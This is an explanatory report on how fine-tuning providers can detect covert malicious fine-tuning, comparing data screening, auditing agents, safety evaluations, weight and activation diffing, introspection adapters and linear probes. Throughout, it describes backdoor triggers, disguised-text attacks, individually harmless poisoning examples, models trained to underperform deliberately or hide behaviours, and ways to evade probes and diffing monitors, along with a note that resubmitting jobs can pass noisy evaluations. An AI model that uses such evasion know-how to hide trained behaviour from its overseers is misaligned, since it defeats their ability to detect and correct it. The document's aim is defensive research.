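Banks therefore have to look at more than one transaction at a time. According to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the FFIEC, a joint body of US bank regulators, a bank must add up all the cash transactions it knows are for the same person on the same day, across all its branches. That rule alone wouldn't catch five deposits on five days. But FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, says such deposits can still be structuring, and the Federal Reserve expects banks to design their programmes to detect it.

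A restaurant that takes in about $9,000 in cash every day would make the same deposits for an innocent reason, so the bank also needs to know something about the customer. An AI provider has a further difficulty because nobody has found a quantity it can add up across training examples the way a bank adds up dollars.

### Refusing what the provider can't explain

The first premise is open to challenge, because a provider could also hold back harmless-looking examples that it can't explain. A bank clerk might likewise question a customer who deposits coins from twelve countries, even if the amount is small.

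Checking training examples one at a time works against some known attacks. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, the conference version of the 2025 paper, notes that checks can easily flag the examples used in earlier attacks as suspicious. The researchers also built an enhanced monitoring system that detected other fine-tuning attacks. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) addresses the 2024 approach with probes that read the model's internal activity, and Li and colleagues think providers may soon learn to recognise that approach. The 99 per cent result therefore applies to GPT-4 and the checks of its time, and the approach would probably do worse against a provider with newer monitors.

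One common measure of how odd a text looks is its perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model were always choosing between 50 equally likely tokens, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary English usually scores low and gibberish scores high.

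But harmless datasets can look odd too. Those in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* included text in Kashmiri and questions about proteins. A model trained on little Kashmiri will have high perplexity even on a children's story in that language. Rejecting everything with high perplexity would therefore shut out many speakers of small languages. Asking the customer what the data is would be fairer, though it costs money and delays the job.

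A provider can make covert training harder by holding back data it can't explain, but it still has to accept examples that are both harmless and ordinary. Davies and colleagues used only examples that were individually harmless and low in perplexity to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service to answer harmful multiple-choice questions, and they evaded their own enhanced monitor.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, also found that specially prepared data could make classifiers detect harmful examples much less often. They propose a defence that controls what the model learns token by token during training, so it doesn't depend on a filter accepting or rejecting whole examples.

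### Can harmless examples add up to harm?

Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from unintended effects of training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 ordinary examples were enough to badly weaken a model's refusals, although nobody had hidden anything in them. The subliminal learning experiments, which used number sequences, suggest that harmless examples can also pass on traits.

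The 2025 demonstration is evidence that individually harmless examples can make a model reveal dangerous knowledge, but only in answers to multiple-choice questions. Each answer is a single choice from options that the person asking has to supply. Someone who wanted practical help with a weapon would need long explanations and answers to follow-up questions. The demonstration doesn't show that a model could give this kind of help while every answer looked harmless.

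However, the premise requires only that harm can sometimes lie in the combination of examples, and multiple-choice answers are enough to establish that. How much damage someone could do this way is still an open question, and the answer matters to a provider deciding how much to spend on defences.

### Judging the file as a whole

If both premises are right, pointwise checks can't be sufficient, but they are still useful. They can catch openly harmful data with little effort, so a dishonest customer has to work harder. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, goes further and describes open fine-tuning services as an inherent security risk. The argument about pointwise checks doesn't prove this, because a provider can also check the dataset as a whole.

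Checking the dataset as a whole avoids the logical obstacle. A harmful file can consist entirely of examples that also appear in honest files, but the same file, base model and settings produce the same model whoever uploads the data, apart from chance variation in training. In principle, a provider that understood training well enough could predict what the model would do from the file, base model and settings.

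In practice, a training file contains too many combinations of examples to inspect. A file of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. The provider has to either know what kind of pattern to look for or predict the effect of the whole file, and the prediction methods tested so far make many mistakes.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* reports tests of an AI auditor on training files from eight published attacks, all of which had passed content moderation, and from five harmless fine-tuning jobs. When the auditor could only read the data, it detected 23.1 per cent of the harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 43.1 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It had most trouble with files whose harm was not obvious from a few examples.

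In the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful, the stricter setting would catch between 4 and 5 harmful jobs and flag about 10 honest ones. The looser setting would catch 8 or 9 harmful jobs and flag 49 honest ones. These false positive rates are rough estimates because they come from 100 audits of the five harmless jobs, so a rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. A provider's customers will also upload a much wider range of honest files.

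If a customer has fine-tuned the same model several times, the provider's dataset-level check should cover all the training files together. Checking only the latest file could miss a pattern spread across several of them.

### Checking the customer

An identity check addresses the customer's intentions more directly. If a known hospital uploads unusual medical data, the provider can ask a named person to explain it and can hold the hospital to its contract. The provider may be able to accept data from the hospital that it would reject from an anonymous account.

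Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) supports such checks for a related problem. In two cases, researchers used Claude for toxin research that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in this kind of work, and that providers also need information about the user's account and institution. The cases involved ordinary use of Claude, not fine-tuning, but anyone reviewing a training file about toxins would face the same uncertainty.

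Fraud limits what identity checks can achieve. Anthropic reports that operators it links to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A check at sign-up doesn't help if somebody else later takes over the account. However, fine-tuning jobs are rarer than chat requests, so a provider could reasonably ask for more proof of identity before each one.

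### Misuse outside research

There appears to be no public case of covert malicious fine-tuning through a provider's service causing real harm. The known successes come from researchers testing the defences. Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological misuse and the copying of its models. Abuse of a fine-tuning service is not among them, but the report is not a complete record because Anthropic selected cases that were notable and new.

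This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Covert training that succeeds has by definition passed the provider's checks, and a provider that catches an attempt may not disclose it. Suppose five customers had tried it at a provider whose check detects 23.1 per cent of harmful files. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 27 per cent chance that the provider caught none of them.

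Criminals may also have easier options. Google reports that underground services such as Xanthorox claim to run their own models but actually rely on jailbroken commercial models and openly available tools. People have also fine-tuned open-weight models for harmful uses and shared them. Someone who can get what they want from an open-weight model has little reason to prepare a deceptive training file, pay a provider and leave a record of the job. Covert fine-tuning would mainly appeal to someone who needed an ability that only a closed model had.

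A case of real misuse gives better evidence that harm can be invisible in any single conversation, though it didn't involve fine-tuning. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible from inside any exchange, although Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning in a few sampled cases.

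OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Even a provider that examined all of a customer's requests together might see only part of that context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of an operation. The dating-app studio also used other companies' models to produce images and to suggest replies for the real people it had hired.

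## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

Data screening can only estimate what training will do. Once training ends, the provider can question the model itself before the customer does. If the model gives an odd answer, the provider can check whether the base model gives it too and search the training file for a cause.

### Fixed tests and pass marks

The simplest test of a fine-tuned model consists of a standard set of harmful requests, a way to score the answers, and a pass mark. If the model gives too many harmful answers, the provider doesn't release it. The test is easy to automate, and the provider can compare scores across models because the requests are always the same.

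Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model as part of the fine-tuning job, using the same approach as for its base models. The test covers the same four harm categories as Microsoft's data screening, and customers can't change the thresholds. If the model fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories it failed and doesn't charge for the training.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes the tools customers use to test their own applications. One version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned for this purpose, generates hostile requests, and another rates the risk in each answer as very low, low, medium or high. The test for fine-tuned models also uses Microsoft's built-in safety measures, so it probably works similarly. If so, the wording of the requests may vary between tests. But the categories and thresholds stay the same, and Microsoft mentions no step that adapts the requests to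 the customer's training file.

OpenAI's test covers 13 categories. A developer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that the system creates the fine-tuned model first and then evaluates it against OpenAI's usage policies. In this case, training succeeded but the evaluation stopped with an internal error. The job failed after the third attempt, although OpenAI had not found any violation. When an evaluation breaks, blocking the model is safer than releasing it untested, but the developer was left with a failed job and nothing to correct.

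### The same data, a different verdict

In October 2025, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety tests. The training file paired questions about analysing data with lists of steps. According to the thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the developer then retrained on an older file that had previously produced a passing model. The new model failed, even though the settings were the same, including the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training.

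According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and customers should wait a day or two before retrying. Developers got the same reply in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* after reporting errors in categories such as hate and sexual content. One of them was training on data unrelated to these subjects. The replies suggest that the fault lay in OpenAI's system rather than in the customers' files.

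Even a test that works properly can give different verdicts on the same data. Training is partly random, which is why Fraser and colleagues got different safety scores from runs with the same data and settings. Token selection is also partly random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

This variation matters most near the pass mark. Suppose a test has 100 requests and allows 5 harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 4 per cent of the time would fail about 21 per cent of such tests, while one that gives them 8 per cent of the time would pass about 18 per cent. A customer who submitted the worse model's job five times would have about a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once. A provider should therefore consider earlier failures when a customer resubmits a job. Microsoft's records would be of limited use for this because they contain only the verdict,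 deployable or not deployable, and not the score.

### Behaviour the test never triggers

A longer test would reduce the effect of chance, but it might still miss harmful behaviour that depends on a condition, such as a certain phrase in the request. Let $q$ be the share of test requests that meet the condition, $h_1$ the rate of harmful answers to those requests, and $h_0$ the rate for all other requests. The model's expected score is

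$$q\,h_1 + (1-q)\,h_0$$

If none of the test requests meets the condition, $q$ is zero and the score is $h_0$. A model that always gives harmful answers under the condition then scores the same as one that never does. Testing with more such requests would only give the provider a more precise estimate of $h_0$.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini demonstrated this problem in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Maliciously fine-tuned models seemed fairly safe when tested with standard harmful requests. The harm became obvious only when the requests met the conditions the training had set up.

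The attacker knows the condition because they prepared the data. But the provider also has the data, so it can look there for clues about what to test.

### An AI investigator

Egler and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. Their auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, with instructions and tools for assessing a fine-tuning job. It can read training examples one by one, or have another model go through the whole file in batches and summarise anything suspicious. It can ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same question. It can run a benchmark, or standard test, of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues collected, either as written or adapted to what it has found in the data. It can also write and run short programs.

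The auditor decides which tools to use and in what order. It might read a few training examples, form a hypothesis about what they train the model to do, and test it by questioning both models. If only the fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer, the training is the likely cause. The audit ends with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the evidence for it, and the provider sets the score at which a job is flagged.

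The researchers tested the auditor on 13 models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced published attacks, including ones that used hidden triggers or disguised text. The other five were benign. Two were trained on public collections of ordinary instructions, one on questions about proteins, one on text in Kashmiri, and one on insecure code written for teaching. The researchers audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones.

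The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates. In the last row, an auditor draws on ten earlier audits of the same job.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
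| Data, questions and benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the auditor detected 19.4 per cent of the malicious models with the benchmark alone, 23.1 per cent with the data alone and 56.2 per cent with all the tools. With no false positives allowed, adapting the benchmark to the data raised the detection rate from 1.9 to 45.3 per cent.

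But more tools didn't always improve the results. An auditor with every tool except the ability to run programs detected only 4.2 per cent of malicious models at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, although it did almost as well as the full version at 5 per cent. The large gap at 1 per cent probably has more to do with the small number of benign audits than with the missing tool, though running programs does help with disguised text. With only 100 benign audits, a 1 per cent rate allows a single false alarm. If two benign audits receive very high scores, the threshold has to go up, and many of the malicious models then fall below it.

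Even if the 100 audits were fully independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1 to about 5 per cent.

Combining audits made the auditor more reliable. Ten auditors investigated the same job separately, then an eleventh read their conclusions, checked their transcripts where necessary and ran more tests before giving the final score. When the auditors could only read the data and question both models, this method detected 49.4 per cent of the malicious models with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit with the same tools. One auditor may fixate on the few examples it reads, while ten are likely to see more of the data.

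A single audit with these tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Even a combined audit would add only about 10% to the cost of a job.

### What the auditor caught and what it got wrong

With all the tools, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It could often decipher disguised text from a few examples, which models could not do when Halawi and colleagues published their attack in 2024. Models with hidden triggers received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data described such models, so Claude might do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

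The auditor did worst on subliminal learning. The training file contained only number sequences, which gave the auditor little basis for a hypothesis. When the auditor flagged this model, it was often because the wording of the requests looked like an attempt to get around safety training.

The 56.2 per cent is an average over eight attacks that the researchers chose. A real attacker would try to pick one that the auditor handles badly, or to mislead the auditor by adding material to the training file. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

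Some of the auditor's objections to benign models were reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Training on ordinary instructions had accidentally weakened another model's refusals. The high scores the auditor gave the protein model seem harder to justify, because they came from mistaking the data for false medical information.

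The researchers called these models benign because nobody trained them to cause harm, but the auditor judges how a model behaves. A provider would also want to know about accidental safety loss, but it should help the customer repair the model rather than close the account. A stronger auditor may not solve the problem, because it may be able to get harmful answers out of almost any model, including one that fine-tuning has not made less safe.

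### When malicious jobs are rare

Half of the models in a research study may be malicious, but at a real provider nearly all customers are likely to be honest. If a share $p$ of jobs is malicious, and a check has detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. With a detection rate of 56.2 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the auditor catches about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 benign jobs, so only about one flag in twenty is correct.

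If the provider rejected every flagged job, it would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. It could instead hold the 106 or so flagged jobs for a person to review, starting from the auditor's written evidence. A service of this size could manage that many reviews. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the auditor would wrongly flag about 500 jobs and still catch only about 6 attackers.

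For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056 per cent, or one in 1,800 benign jobs. Five benign models are too few to test whether an auditor is that accurate. To be 95 per cent confident that it is, the provider would have to audit about 5,300 varied, benign jobs without a false alarm. A large provider may have enough past jobs to do this, but outside researchers generally don't have access to them.

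### Reading the change in a model's activity

Egler and colleagues' auditor sees only the training data and the models' answers. The provider can also compare the internals of the original and fine-tuned models, a method called model diffing. The comparison could reveal a hidden behaviour even if nobody has thought of the question that would trigger it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, unrelated to the training data, through both models. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

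$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activity halfway through the model at token $j$ of passage $x$, and $N$ is the number of passages. They then translated this difference into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the list included "culinary". They also added an exaggerated version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity, which made it write text resembling its training data.

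Using these clues and at most five questions to each pair of models, an AI agent identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of 33 fine-tuned models. With the clues alone, it identified the aim for 82 per cent. An agent without the clues identified it for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The agent with clues and questions also described the training in considerable detail for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without clues.

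One of the models had learned to love cats from number sequences. The agent discovered this without asking the model any questions, although Egler and colleagues' auditor found this kind of training the hardest to detect. This is only one model with a harmless trait, but comparing internal activity may help when the training data doesn't reveal what a model has learned.

However, all 33 models had learned something narrow and unusual, which the researchers think is why the traces were so clear. If all the training examples share a theme, a model can fit them better by representing that theme all the time, even when it processes unrelated text. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared, and broad chat training left hardly any. The method would probably work well on a support-desk classifier and less well on a general assistant trained on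 varied conversations. The 91 per cent also measures only success at naming a model's theme, which is different from deciding whether the model is dangerous.

*Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the two models' output probabilities. It runs general text through both and lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often makes more likely. The paper also describes two difficult audits. In one, teams had to find 52 hidden biases in a model, and some failed even after tens of hours of work. In the other, a team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and classified only one correctly.

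*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to detect harmful training without identifying the subject of that training. The method compares the model's activity before and after fine-tuning on 10 to 30 prompts, removes changes that seem to reflect only writing style, and measures what is left. In the main experiment, it distinguished contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, even when only 1 per cent of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. Tests of these models' answers found nothing. Training on a harmless legal persona produced no signal.

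But the models in that study had only 0.5 to 2 billion weights, and the prompts were on the same subject as the harmful data. A provider would have to choose prompts without knowing that subject. Parekh also set the threshold to give a false positive rate of up to 2.5 per cent, which could mean wrongly flagging about 250 of every 10,000 harmless jobs.

### Reading the change in the weights

A provider can also compare the weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's matrices from those of the fine-tuned model and break each difference into simpler parts:

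$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning has changed the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change. The researchers keep the 20 directions with the largest changes for each of two matrices in every layer. Then they run ordinary conversations through the model and record how closely its activity lines up with each direction. If a later conversation produces a value outside the range seen so far, the system flags the conversation and widens the range.

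If the conversations are all of the same ordinary kind, the latest of $n$ has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the expected false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 conversations would keep the rate to 1 per cent or less.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on nine kinds of model with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. For eight kinds, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of conversations containing the trigger, with false positive rates below 1 per cent. For the ninth, it flagged 66.7 per cent, which the researchers say was because the trigger words were also common in the ordinary conversations.

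These results are about catching a trigger when somebody uses it. Before release, the provider can only run sample conversations through the model and examine the ones that stand out. As Zhong and Raghunathan point out, this can't reveal a backdoor if none of the sample conversations contains the trigger. A fixed test has the same limitation. The method can still reveal unexpected training, however. In a million sample conversations, the researchers found signs that three well-known open-weight models had been trained on prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

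In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the directions straight into words, so they don't need a sample that contains the trigger. A direction in the middle of a model may change its meaning in the later layers, so they estimate the average effect of those layers and apply it to the direction before looking for matching words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list of matches.

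They built several backdoored versions of the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B and compared the main methods on all of them. The best method, which reads the weights, ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This result shows how good the clue is but doesn't measure how well the method detects backdoors, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A provider would have to pick it out from lists for every layer.

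Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained models to evade the comparisons. They could hide a backdoor from the methods that compare activity and outputs, or from those that compare weights, so no single method worked against both kinds of evasion. They did this by changing the training procedure or rearranging the model's weights. Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft can't freely do either, because the provider runs the training, offers only a few settings and keeps the weights. The comparisons may therefore be harder to evade in such a service than in a model downloaded from a stranger. A service like Tinker, whose customers can write their own training methods, would have less of this advantage.

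Recovering the exact trigger is harder than detecting that a backdoor exists. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a method that runs the models and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. By contrast, a model trained to read weights recovered none of 100 triggers. Some detectors examine only the weights added by low-rank adaptation. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests one such detector, but assumes that the attacker has not adapted to it.

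### Making a model describe what it learned

Instead of interpreting the weights from outside, a provider can try to get the model to report what it has learned. Simply asking is unreliable. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a small set of added weights that makes fine-tuned models answer such questions more accurately. In terms of low-rank adaptation, each affected matrix becomes

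$$W = W_0 + B_c A_c + B_r A_r$$

where $B_c A_c$ is the customer's change and $B_r A_r$ is the researchers' addition. To train the addition, they made almost 700 models with known behaviours, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling, and rewarded accurate descriptions of them. The same addition then works on new models fine-tuned from the same base. An earlier version of the idea, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), worked only for behaviours similar to those in its training.

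Shenoy and colleagues tested the method on nine models that had undergone covert malicious fine-tuning, although the adapter's training had included nothing like this kind of fine-tuning. A summarising program turned the models' reports into five guesses about each model. One of the guesses was right in 57.8 per cent of the trials, and the method caught seven of the nine models at least once. The reports showed that the models would comply with harmful requests, but not how a user had to disguise those requests.

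This figure isn't directly comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2 per cent, because the auditing agent had to separate malicious models from benign ones, while here every model had a hidden behaviour and the system had five chances to name it. The adapter also has a high false positive rate, because models using it tend to claim behaviours from the adapter's training that they don't have. In a test for deliberate underperformance, two models that did underperform deliberately reported behaviour of this kind in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but other models also did so in 15.8 per cent of theirs.

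The reports may be more useful as leads for an investigator. Shenoy and colleagues gave the adapter to an AI agent investigating 56 models trained to hide a troubling behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. Preparing an adapter takes hundreds of training models, but a provider could then use it on every job that starts from the same base model. The adapter also seems to work better on larger models. In one series of tests, accuracy rose from 37.7 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent in one with 14 billion.

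*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents another way to get a plain-language description, by searching for written instructions that approximate the effect of the fine-tuning. In tests of covert malicious fine-tuning on two open-weight models, the method recovered openly harmful instructions. A reviewer could understand these without knowing how the attacker had disguised the data.

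### Telling a harmful change from an ordinary one

Fine-tuning always changes a model, so a difference from the base model is not enough to show malicious training. To account for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same requests, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two of their apparent successes were not detections. One method ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the controls. It had found something the model had learned to recognise, whether or not any harmful behaviour was attached to it.

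*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) directly measures false alarms on honestly fine-tuned models. Its method looks for a task on which someone has poisoned the training data. It named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and flagged about 3 per cent of the clean ones. In a group of 48 clean models, most of the false alarms came from a single model, which had learned to write sentences in a particular format and used the word "record" in almost every answer. The base model never used the word for that task, so the method had detected a real change, but the change came from honest training data. At this rate, a provider with 10,000 jobs, 10 of them from attackers, would have to investigate about 300 false alarms to find 5 of the attackers.

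## Monitoring the model in use

A model trained to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase can pass every test that leaves the phrase out. But to exploit the model, someone has to send it the phrase, and that request has to pass through the provider's servers. Usage monitoring lets the provider examine requests that its testers didn't think of.

The provider can filter individual requests and answers, monitor the model's internal activity as it runs, and look for patterns in an account's activity over time. It can do this for as long as customers use their fine-tuned models, even after it has stopped accepting new training jobs.

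### Filters on requests and answers

Microsoft checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time, for both base and fine-tuned models, and filters out whatever exceeds the configured thresholds. According to its developer guide *Safety checks*, OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer briefly while it runs further checks, and sends it to the user only if it passes.

These filters are separate from the model, so a customer's training can't weaken them. If training accidentally removes some of a shop chatbot's refusals and it starts to explain how to commit fraud, the filter can still block the answer. The provider can also update a filter after release to protect every model already in service, without retesting each one.

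But a filter of this kind checks only the text. If a customer has trained a model to understand disguised harmful requests and to disguise its answers, the filter may flag neither.

### How a linear probe works

To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what the request means. That meaning may then show up in the model's internal activity even if it is invisible in the text.

A linear probe is a simple way to look for it. At each of its 80 layers, Llama-3.1-70B represents every token as a list of 8,192 numbers. The probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

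$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ is the list of probe weights and $b$ is a constant. A total of −3 gives a score of about 0.05, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. To train the probe, researchers record $h$ for many harmful and harmless requests, then adjust $w$ and $b$ until the harmful ones score high and the harmless ones low. The probe is called linear because it only adds up weighted numbers. It therefore works only if a flat boundary can separate most harmful requests from the harmless ones.

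The model calculates $h$ anyway, so a probe needs very little extra computation. Researchers first used probes to study what information a model's activity contained. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers have since turned probes into safety monitors, which often detect trouble earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading AI companies already use probes as safeguards.

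### A benchmark of harmless and harmful fine-tuning

Youstra and colleagues compared a probe with other monitors in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (August 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B separately on several datasets to produce both harmless and harmful models.

The six main harmless datasets covered things honest customers want, such as general question answering, knowledge of proteins and imitation of a stronger model's answers. Another 57 small ones each covered one exam subject. The researchers tested the harmless models with ordinary requests from the relevant field and with openly harmful requests, since somebody may misuse an honest customer's model. Each of the seven harmful models had learned to answer harmful requests that were disguised in a different way, and the researchers tested these models only with disguised harmful requests.

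The researchers compared four monitors. The first was OpenAI's Moderation API. The second was a Claude model instructed to watch for disguised messages and given some examples. The third was the fine-tuned model itself, with similar instructions. It can decode the disguised messages because it was trained on them, but a dishonest customer could also train it to give false verdicts. The fourth was a linear probe that read the activity at layer 32 after the final token of the text. The researchers trained the probe on activity from eight fine-tuned models, four harmless and four harmful.

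| Monitor | Average detection rate, harmful models | Lowest detection rate | Accuracy on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | Under 0.1% | 0% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Claude | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Linear probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6–100% |

Three of the seven disguises were not in the probe's training data. The probe detected 96.8 and 99.3 per cent of harmful requests in the two that resembled disguises it was trained on, and 99.5 per cent in the third, which was of an entirely new kind. Its detection rate of over 99 per cent is an average, and it missed about 3 per cent of harmful requests in one disguise. Claude made no errors on five of the disguises but missed more than half of the harmful requests in another, which makes it hard to rely on.

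When the researchers trained the probe only on plain text, it performed poorly on unseen disguises. Adding a single kind of disguise to the training data greatly improved its performance, and each further kind helped a little more. A provider would therefore need examples of the general type of attack, but not of every variant.

Youstra and colleagues also found that signs of harm are spread widely through the model's activity. They trained a probe, removed the pattern it used from the data, and trained another on what was left, repeating this hundreds of times. The probes stayed almost perfect for about 100 rounds and did better than chance until around the 300th. A single probe could therefore miss harm that shows up in a different pattern. Running several probes at once might reduce this risk and would also give an attacker more probes to evade.

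### What the benchmark leaves open

The researchers' main caveat is that they didn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it. Earlier research had found that further training can help a model evade probes. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* adds that some open-weight models can evade simple probes without extra training when a prompt tells them to control their internal activity. Customers of a fine-tuning service can't inspect the provider's probe or the model's activity, so they would find it harder to tell whether an evasion was working, though every blocked answer would give them a clue.

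The benchmark also covers only one family of attacks. Youstra and colleagues didn't train their probe to detect Davies and colleagues' attack, in which each example is harmless on its own, and they left that test for later work.

The probe might also flag harmless requests from honest customers if they are written in an obscure notation or a language the model rarely encounters. Every disguised request in the test was harmful, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise disguise rather than harm. Youstra and colleagues describe its false positive rate as low to moderate, but even a rate of 0.4 per cent would mean 4,000 wrong flags for every million harmless requests. They suggest using two thresholds, with the provider rejecting requests that score very high and sending doubtful ones for review.

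### When fine-tuning puts a probe out of date

Youstra and colleagues trained their probe on activity from several fine-tuned models. Training one probe on the base model and using it for every customer would take less work, but Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that this often fails.

Duan trained probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then kept the probes fixed as the models changed. Each probe was scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

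Compressing the models by storing their weights less precisely did almost no damage. Ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation lowered the score by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of cases, or 54 per cent when combined with compression. In about 14 per cent of cases, fine-tuning left the probe with a score below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. Across all the changes, including compression, the probes for personal information had large drops 57 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those that detected requests to refuse.

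The fine-tuned models usually still held the information, but in a different place. New probes trained on these models recovered about 98 per cent of the lost score in a typical case. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and finds a matrix $A$ that maps the new activity $h'$ approximately back to the old, so that the original probe works on $A h'$. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this restored at least half of the lost score or brought the score back above 0.70.

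These results fit with those of Youstra and colleagues. A probe trained on several fine-tuned models can learn a pattern they share, but training on the base model alone does nothing to favor patterns that survive fine-tuning. Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning. A provider would therefore have to run a test for every customer's job, though much of it could be automated. The repair may not work as well against a customer who has deliberately trained the model to hide what the probe is meant to detect. The study also covered only two small models, so the failure rates could be quite different in a large commercial one.

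### Patterns across an account

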